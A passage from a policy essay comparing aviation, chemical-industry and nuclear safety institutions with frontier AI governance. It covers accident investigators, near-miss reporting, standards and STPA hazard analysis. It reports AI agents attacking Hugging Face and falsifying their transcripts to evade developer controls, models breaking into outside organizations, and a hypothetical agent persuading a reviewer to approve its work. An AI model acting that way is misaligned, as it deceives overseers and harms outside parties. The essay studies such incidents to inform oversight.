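Activity rose after every crash in the United States and fell after both crashes abroad. The researchers took this as support for the FAA's reputation as a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people die. But six crashes is a small sample, and the ValuJet figure is large partly because the FAA had done little in the year before. The biggest increase was in spot checks of maintenance, which an agency can order in a day. The index is much worse at capturing new requirements. The index fell after the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, but Mozdzanowska credits that crash with leading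 to the FAA's later mandate for an enhanced GPWS, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain ahead.

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, however, finds that after five disasters, including Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, representatives in Congress were on average less likely to vote for bills connected with those disasters. One possible explanation is that a disaster gets a bill to a vote without changing many members' minds, but the voting data can't test this because they include only bills that reached the floor.

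Some accidents changed very little. The 1978 San Diego collision killed many more people than Cerritos, but no TCAS mandate followed. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, the NTSB blamed the airline crew for not telling controllers that they had lost sight of the other aircraft, and also blamed procedures that let controllers rely on pilots to keep apart by sight when the controllers could have separated the aircraft themselves. Addressing those findings required better procedures but not a new device.

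Dust explosions are a worse example of delay. A cloud of fine dust from plastic, sugar or metal can explode if ignited. In 2006, after several such accidents, including one that killed six workers in North Carolina in 2003, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA write a rule. Exploding sugar dust then killed 14 people at a refinery in Georgia in 2008, and iron dust killed five in Tennessee in 2011. At a 2012 hearing of the Senate health, education and labor committee, a witness complained that OSHA still had no rule nearly six years after the recommendation.

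Several practices also spread without a trigger accident. ICI's engineers were using HAZOP for years before Flixborough, airlines were teaching CRM for at least six years before the Northwest crash at Detroit, and most of the largest AI developers had frameworks before the attack on Hugging Face. In the early 1990s the US airlines' fatal accident rate stopped falling, while traffic was expected to double within 15 to 20 years. At a constant rate, crashes would double too, and according to the trade magazine ISHN, the industry worried that this forecast increase would alarm the public.

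So accidents are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety practice to become standard. But in the American cases with a trigger accident, the accident led officials to require a practice that some people already wanted.

### A remedy on hand

Mozdzanowska argues that the response to an accident depends on whether a remedy already exists. If it does, officials can require it before the public loses interest. Otherwise the pressure can at best pay for research. Several accidents in her study and elsewhere make it possible to check this:

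| Accident | Remedy available at the time | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Radar and more controllers | Radar control above 18,000 feet |
| TWA Flight 514, 1974 | GPWS, already on sale | Final rule in 17 days |
| Microburst crash at New York, 1975 | None | Basic wind sensors soon afterwards, effective radar in 1994 |
| San Diego collision, 1978 | A prototype that could not handle dense traffic | No mandate |
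| Cerritos collision, 1986 | TCAS, close to airline trials | Law in 16 months |
| Dust explosions, 2003 to 2011 | A rule for grain plants | No general rule by 2012 |

Protection against microbursts came slowly because no solution was ready. A microburst is a sudden, violent downdraft that can push an aircraft into the ground during landing. Scientists had identified the danger by the early 1970s but needed about a decade, and several more crashes, to understand it. Engineers then needed another decade to build a radar that could give a reliable warning. Public pressure continued throughout, and Mozdzanowska shows that each crash brought new research or a partial fix, but the first radar did not enter service until 19 years after the New York crash.

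The three midair collisions are a better test because the accidents were similar while TCAS improved. Only the collision that happened when TCAS was nearly ready led to a mandate. Dust explosions are the exception, because a remedy and repeated accidents did not lead to a general rule. OSHA had a rule for grain plants, and it had reportedly cut deaths from dust explosions there by 95% (ISHN). One difference is that an airliner crash kills many members of the public at once and makes front-page news, whereas a dust explosion kills workers at one plant.

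Having a remedy ready also has a drawback, because officials under pressure tend to take whatever is available. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airports installed the baggage scanners that already existed. Critics have since said that the scanners added delays and only a little security, and Mozdzanowska warns that such equipment is hard to replace once installed. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that some well-publicized accidents cause a loss of public confidence that the technical facts do not justify, and that the resulting political pressure is counterproductive. TCAS would not have given the Cerritos crew an order to climb or descend, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have required an ability that OpenAI already had. In both cases, the accident led people to support a remedy they already had in mind, with little regard for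 how well it fit what had happened.

The comparable remedies for AI would have been the monitoring and isolation of tests, which OpenAI adopted within weeks. Congress could not require them in a single sentence, as it had with TCAS II, because it had no standard for how good the monitoring and isolation must be.

### How long rules take

The 28 months that the rules took after Cerritos and Pasadena can be compared with the time taken by other federal rules. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) examined 76 significant FAA rules from fiscal years 1995 to 2000. The FAA finished 29 of them, taking a median of about 2½ years from formal start to final rule, although six took ten years or more. The TCAS rule was close to that median, so the Cerritos accident did not make the FAA write it much faster than usual.

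Of 12 NTSB recommendations that led to rulemaking, the FAA began work on about a third within six months but left another third for at least five years. The NTSB first asked for a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) 34 months before the FAA proposed a rule, and it asked for crew exercises in airline training six and a half years before the FAA proposed to require crew resource management (CRM) training. Orders from Congress helped somewhat. The FAA started on about 60% of the rules that Congress had ordered within six months, but a quarter still waited five years or more.

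OSHA is much slower. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 7 years 9 months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The average for standards issued in the 1990s was almost 10 years. A quarter took at least 10 years, and OSHA took 50% longer than the EPA, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The 19-year rule covered scaffolding. A rule on construction cranes took nearly a decade, and several cranes fell and killed people while OSHA was working on it, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

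The process safety rule was fast by comparison. OSHA took 19 months to get from proposal to final rule, about half its average of 39 months. Congress had set a deadline for the rule, and the nine OSHA standards with a deadline from a statute or a court took 4 years 7 months on average, which GAO puts at about half the time of the rest. Some of the difference may come from Congress choosing rules that were already well advanced. OSHA had published its process safety proposal four months before Congress set the deadline. But a deadline also gives an agency a reason to keep working on a rule.

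Agencies often put work aside, and accidents are one reason. Both of GAO's reports describe staff dropping one rule to work on another that has become more urgent, and GAO names highly publicized accidents among the pressures that keep changing the FAA's priorities. An accident can therefore speed up one rule by slowing others. In 1998 the FAA tried to fix its delays with new committees, a manual and a target of 450 days from the start of work to a proposed rule. The share of projects that reached a proposed rule within that time fell from 47% in the three years before the reform to 19% in the three years after.

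California's SB 53 avoided these steps because a legislature can pass a statute in one session without a cost-benefit analysis, and SB 53 needed no technical rule to take effect. That is part of why AI frameworks became law so quickly. AI rules would probably take longer if a federal law required an agency to write detailed standards. If the time horizon kept doubling at its 2023 to 2025 rate, it would double about six times before an agency working at the FAA's median pace finished the rule.

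### Whether the law led or followed

Regulators often copy existing industry practice. When Congress created OSHA, it ordered the agency to adopt existing industry consensus standards within two years, without asking for public comment. This was the fastest way to make law, but it also fixed the industry's practice of around 1970 in place. According to GAO, hundreds of OSHA's requirements are still based on about 200 such standards, and the vast majority of those have not changed since, despite decades of new equipment. The process safety rule also borrowed from industry guides, and SB 53 followed the frameworks that developers already had.

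The case against calling this mere copying is that the leading companies were not the ones a law was for. How many operators already followed a practice when the law arrived varied enormously:

| Requirement | Who already followed the practice |
| --- | --- |
| TCAS II, 1987 | One or two trial aircraft |
| PSM, 1992 | No industry fully; some establishments followed some provisions |
| CRM at larger airlines, 1995 | 35% of pilots through the FAA's voluntary program, and others through their airlines' own courses |
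| CRM at small operators, 2011 | 66 of 1,625 operators, about 4% |
| Frontier safety frameworks, 2025 | Most of the largest developers |

For TCAS and the small charter operators, the law clearly came before the practice. Airlines were divided over GPWS. Several installed it early and showed that it worked at an affordable price, while the Air Transport Association lobbied against a mandate on behalf of members that did not want it. According to Mozdzanowska, once the device existed, insurers could also charge more for aircraft without it, which gave airlines another reason to buy it. She gives no premiums or dates, but this is the clearest sign of insurers' influence in any of the aviation cases.

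The most dramatic figures come from cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a lung disease of textile workers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that the government estimated 51,290 cases in 1978, the year OSHA first limited the dust, and expected the rule to cut that number to 29,245. A 1983 study found 1,710. The two counts came from different studies, which may have defined a case differently, and Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation. Even so, a fall of about 97% in five years is hard to explain without the rule. The grain industry opposed its own dust standard, but its trade association later called the standard remarkably effective, according to ISHN, citing Public Citizen.

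These cases differ mostly in whether an operator could see the benefit for itself. HAZOP spread without a mandate because a company that found faults on paper could start its plant on time. Larger airlines adopted CRM because it gave them better crews and some protection against their worst accidents, but many small airlines, for which the cost per pilot mattered more, did not. TCAS protected against a collision that an airline might never have, at an estimated cost to the industry of hundreds of millions of dollars. No airline equipped its fleet until Congress required all of them to do so together.

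Frontier safety frameworks combine a duty to publish with a duty to hold back some models. Publishing a framework costs little and helps a developer with governments and recruits, and the practice spread in about two years with little legal force behind it. Holding back a model while competitors go ahead is expensive and brings the developer little visible benefit. Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so in February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, and the law did not prevent this.

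## What AI lacks that aviation and the process industries had

When Congress ordered airlines to install the collision-avoidance system TCAS in 1987, the FAA could test the equipment against a published standard, the NTSB could investigate any later collision, and NASA was already collecting pilots' reports of close calls. Frontier AI developers lack most of this support. Aviation and the process industries sometimes lacked it too, and their experience helps in judging which gaps matter.

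### An investigator with legal powers

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The Board can subpoena evidence, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company risks less by cooperating.

AI has no such investigator. METR and Redwood examined the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI decided what they could look into. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists also helps supervise general-purpose models. The panel can raise concerns, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) it cannot itself compel access or make anyone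 act on its findings.

Other authorities do have strong powers. California subpoenaed OpenAI, and European officials can evaluate a system they consider risky. But these officials are looking for violations, so a company that may have to pay a penalty has reason to tell them as little as possible. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability in Europe and to set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation does. It warns that operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators to politicize them, when the same organizations operate, regulate and investigate.

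Two bills in the US Senate would create new boards, and the one in Senator Edward Markey's bill would be more like the NTSB. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and could not regulate anyone. It would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so it might have taken up the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a case where a model helped someone make a pathogen. Draft text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, apparently inside NIST. The Secretary of Commerce and the heads of NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose members. A board chosen this way would find it awkward to criticize those agencies, whereas the NTSB often criticizes the FAA.

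Even a good accident investigator can only recommend changes. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations after the 2025 Washington collision. One of the 11 called for ADS-B In receivers, which the NTSB had long requested. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, the agency's chair said simulations showed that the receivers could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

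The process industries also show that safety rules can become mandatory before an accident investigator starts work. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but it did not start work until 1998, more than five years after OSHA's process safety rule took effect.

### Confidential reports of near misses

The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to a reporting system, though it did not cause the rule on ground proximity warnings. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

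The FAA started a voluntary reporting program on April 30, 1975, five months after the crash. It soon handed the reports to NASA because, as the agency put it in a passage quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it handles a report:

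1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or condition, including their own mistakes. Their name goes on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It forwards those reports to the authorities with the names left in.
3. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy.
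4. NASA deletes any other details that could identify the people involved.
5. Specialists, including retired controllers and active and retired pilots, analyze the report. If it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still act on what it learns elsewhere. If a pilot leaves an assigned altitude and the FAA notices on radar, it may record a violation. It will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was incompetent. The FAA must also have found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot must be able to prove, with the stamped strip, that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

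ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 50 years it has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports. Their number also depends on who decides to write, so they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented. Some of NASA's claims about ASRS are generous. For example, it says that the collision-avoidance system TCAS had its beginnings in ASRS, but engineers had demonstrated a transponder-based design in 1974, two years before ASRS received its first report.

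AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The existing laws put the duty to report on companies and mostly wait for harm:

| Scheme | Who reports | Does it cover near misses? | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASRS | Individuals, voluntarily | Yes | NASA, which cannot punish them |
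| EU AI Act | Companies, within 2 to 15 days | No | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's emergency services office |
| Markey's bill | Companies and individuals, voluntarily | Yes, for cybersecurity | The new board |

The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under California's law it would probably count only as deception. For that, the law requires that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack qualifies, and OpenAI would judge that first.

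Monitoring software does not seem to remove AI developers' need for people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack, but word of it did not spread.

But anonymity would be harder to provide for AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of crews fly similar routes. Only a few companies run large tests of AI agents, so a competitor could probably guess which one a report described. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations as early as April, the nearest parallel to the near miss before Flight 514. A shared system could have warned OpenAI only if someone at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins at the time and been willing to report them.

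The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, takes a different approach from NASA's program. Developers would file a first report and add details later, according to a press release from Rep. Moran's office. The government could share reports with law enforcement where appropriate. Concern about that kind of use led the FAA to give its own reporting program to NASA. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news coverage and outside submissions. The Federation of American Scientists considers two of the main ones better suited to public accountability than to government use.

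### Knowing whether a safeguard works

Aviation and the process industries had agreed-upon measures for equipment but never found good ones for anything else. Engineers could count TCAS alerts per flight hour and measure how many gallons a minute a relief valve discharged. After forty years, researchers still can't say how many accidents CRM training prevents or what share of a plant's hazards a HAZOP finds.

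Some AI safeguards resemble equipment. A tester can attack a filter thousands of times and count the successes, which no one could do with midair collisions. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a useful rule:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 test attacks in a row fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would succeed. At a rate of one in 1,000, though, a criminal who tried 10,000 times would expect ten successes. The tester's estimate also assumes that the criminal's attacks are like the tester's, but a capable criminal would look for attacks the tester missed.

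The gap is therefore partly a lack of agreement among developers, who have no common rule for how many attacks a safeguard must survive, who should carry them out, or what failure rate is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, but these grade audits rather than safeguards. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the next one for the leading companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They also want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Insurers can't supply a measure in the meantime, since they have no loss history for AI.

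### Standards precise enough to check

ASME's code for pressure vessels gives the minimum wall thickness of a cylindrical tank:

thickness = P × R ÷ (S × E − 0.6 × P)

Here P is the pressure, R the inside radius, S the stress the steel is allowed to carry and E a factor for weld quality. A tank with a 30-inch radius and perfect welds (E = 1), holding 200 pounds per square inch in steel allowed to carry 20,000, needs a wall of 6,000 ÷ 19,880, or about 0.30 inches, before any allowance for corrosion. An inspector with a gauge can reject a thinner wall on the spot.

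The main AI standards describe how an organization should manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organization to have an AI policy, assess its risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does. The auditor can confirm that a company assesses the risk of an agent escaping from its sandbox, but the standard sets no minimum strength for the sandbox. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and similarly general, though NIST added a companion document on generative AI in 2024.

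In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline and released a draft on quality management for public comment that October. These standards are for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Even when complete, they will not cover how a frontier developer should contain an agent. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap in AI generally.

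AI is not unusual in lacking standards, which have usually come late. The performance standards for TCAS appeared nine years after its first workable form, and the international HAZOP standard took more than thirty. An early standard would not always help either, since it can go out of date, as many of OSHA's have. But without something like the ASME formula, an independent audit of an AI developer can mostly check only whether the company followed its own policy.

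### A regulator that can ground a product

An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and the FAA can ground it afterwards. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The case shows the limits of approval, because the FAA had certified the aircraft and delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. The FAA was also among the last major regulators to ground it.

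Approval before operation was less common in the process industries. British offshore operators needed a regulator to accept their safety case, but American chemical plants do not need OSHA's approval before they start up.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a government to approve a frontier model before release, but the European Commission can order a company to withdraw one. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge. The FRONTIER Act's other parts include independent audits, incident reporting and the override of state law in three specific areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the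 forum LessWrong.

Developers can point out that they already shut models down faster than a regulator could, as OpenAI did within days of tracing the July attack. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and only after it had noticed the problem. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can keep running it.

### An industry body that inspects its members

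On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but other members' chief executives learn them, so an executive with a badly run plant can expect to be embarrassed when they meet.

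The companies also have a financial reason to watch each other. As Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance, the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor operator contribute if the damages from a major accident at any US plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

INPO has needed a regulator's backing. It criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the operating company's board, and the top executives left soon afterwards.

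Airlines have a looser arrangement, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which airlines, unions and government agencies formed in 1997. It looks for dangerous trends in flight data and voluntary reports before they cause accidents. James Higgins, a professor of aviation, writes that its members decided early on not to compete on safety (Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*). AI companies do compete on safety, and if Amodei is right that safety attracts recruits to Anthropic, the company has some reason not to give that advantage away.

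The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, helps developers share research and agree on good practice, but it does not inspect them. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do part of INPO's work, but each company makes its own arrangements, and its rivals would not learn the results. Unlike reactor operators, AI developers also don't share the costs of each other's accidents, though they would under the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposes.

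The nuclear industry took almost nine months after Three Mile Island to set up INPO, and by early December the AI industry had had less than five months to respond to the attack on Hugging Face.

### A hazard analysis method suited to AI

Most frontier developers look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Their safety frameworks do not describe a systematic method for finding hazards, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). HAZOP would fit AI badly because it is built around flows and pressures and is weak on human and organizational failure.

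STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from a different idea, that accidents happen when someone or something fails to keep a system within safe limits, even if every component works. It has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls what, including people, teams and software, and what information comes back to them.
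3. For every command on the map, ask how it could cause a hazard.
4. Work out why each of those failures might happen.

Mylius tried the method on a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might send the company's confidential code to outsiders. One of the commands on his map is an order to shut the agent down, which comes from the team responsible for the safeguards. STPA asks about it in four standard ways:

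| Way the command can fail | Failure in this case |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The agent is sending out code and the team does not stop it |
| Someone gives it wrongly | The team stops the agent when nothing has happened |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team delays after detecting an attempt |
| It lasts the wrong length of time | The team keeps the agent off long after solving the problem |

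Mylius then asked why the team might delay. He answered that managers want the research finished, the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and everyone persuades themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, all without any component failing. He published this in September 2025, and the following June OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue. The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI's account does not blame commercial pressure, but the method had directed attention to the decision that mattered.

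The study is still modest evidence for STPA. Mylius worked from a published description, with no information from inside a company. He followed up four failures as illustrations and does not claim they were the most important. They include a reset that leaves some of the agent's memory intact and a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve its work. He compared his results with a safety argument that was only a sketch, so finding gaps in it was not difficult. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same things.

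He recommends a trial in which one or two people at a developer would use STPA to analyze a single threat and compare the results with those of the company's existing process. He answers the objection that STPA is slow and expensive by citing Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months tried it on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also responds to the objection that its results depend on judgment, arguing that statistics are little help with accidents that have never happened. A company could also use AI models for some of the work, because STPA divides it into small steps that a person can check.

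This gap would be among the easiest to close. ICI's engineers needed about four years to develop HAZOP, but STPA already exists, and aviation, rail and car companies use it.

### What AI has that the older industries lacked

A few companies matter most for frontier AI, whereas OSHA's process safety rule applied to almost 25,000 establishments. Six company leaders signed the White House accord together. If all six adopted a practice, it would cover much of the frontier, but not developers in other countries or companies that release open models.

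A developer can also change its product centrally. Airlines needed years to fit TCAS to their fleets, one aircraft at a time. A company that improves a filter on its own servers immediately protects every customer who uses those servers. A mistake spreads just as quickly, though, and developers don't have to get changes approved first, whereas the FAA requires approval for a modified aircraft.

AI's most useful advantage is that developers can record every action an agent takes and much of its written reasoning, which is more than any cockpit recorder captures. Aviation analysts now study flight recorder data from ordinary flights as well as crashes, and Higgins credits this with much of the industry's progress. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and make them available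 to investigators. Governments could require this, as they do in aviation.

These logs can be less trustworthy than a flight recorder. Some of the July agents rewrote their transcripts, whereas a pilot can't rewrite the flight data during the flight. Sidhu and colleagues add that logs of customers' conversations raise privacy problems, and that agents' current memory systems may not let investigators trace what happened when several agents work together.

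### Is the comparison fair?

Some researchers want to copy the older institutions fairly directly. Higgins would set up an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and add a button to every AI product for reporting unsafe answers to both the company and the shared body. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for features common to nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, so that the AI field does not have to reinvent risk management. Others look to nuclear weapons and propose an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

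Others would begin with voluntary schemes. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia have been key to improving safety. It argues that such schemes can use the companies' own expertise without burdening them too much. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that many building blocks of a US safety framework already exist, including voluntary commitments by developers, though it has an interest in that conclusion. HAZOP spread without a law, which supports the case for voluntary schemes.

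Opponents of self-regulation doubt that companies' goodwill will survive competition. After Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, Representative Lori Trahan wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive. RAND studied seven American security regimes as models for AI. It notes that competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate, but also that overly strict rules could shut out small firms. INPO's history supports both positions, because its inspections began voluntarily but had a regulator and a shared financial risk behind them. Frontier AI developers have neither yet, so a voluntary body for AI would probably be weaker than INPO.

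The more basic objection is that AI is too different for any of these comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that even where the cases differ, a comparison can supply concepts and warnings and get people to take ambitious proposals seriously. If a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI, it helps to know that before copying it.

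The speed of AI development is a problem mainly for the older safety practices that assume a stable product. A certificate for an aircraft design can stay useful for decades, but a finding about an AI model may be out of date in weeks. Incident reporting does not require a stable product, and an investigator could work on AI much as the NTSB works on aircraft.

Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison with TCAS and HAZOP in particular. TCAS assumes that neither crew wants to collide, and the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations. But nuclear and chemical plants must also guard against attackers, which is why RAND included both industries in its study. Their security rules, rather than their safety rules, contain precedents for protecting model weights.

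The hardest objection is that AI developers may be unable to learn from accidents as aviation did. Aviation became safe largely by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left most of the world intact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people will have to get the first sufficiently powerful system right on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave no one able to correct it. If he is right, an accident investigator for AI, like the NTSB in aviation, would have no such failure to study until it was too late.

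Weaker AI systems may fail first, which would let people learn from their failures before more capable systems fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under human control in the end, and investigators learned a good deal from them. Those lessons will help if more capable systems fail in similar ways, but much less if those systems learn to hide what they are doing, because the July investigation depended on plans the agents had written down.

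The other answer is to look for failures before building the system, as ICI's team did with the drawings of its phenol plant. For an accident with no survivors, HAZOP and STPA, which look for hazards in advance, are better precedents than the NTSB, which investigates accidents after they happen. But even HAZOP's users learned what their studies had missed by running the plants.
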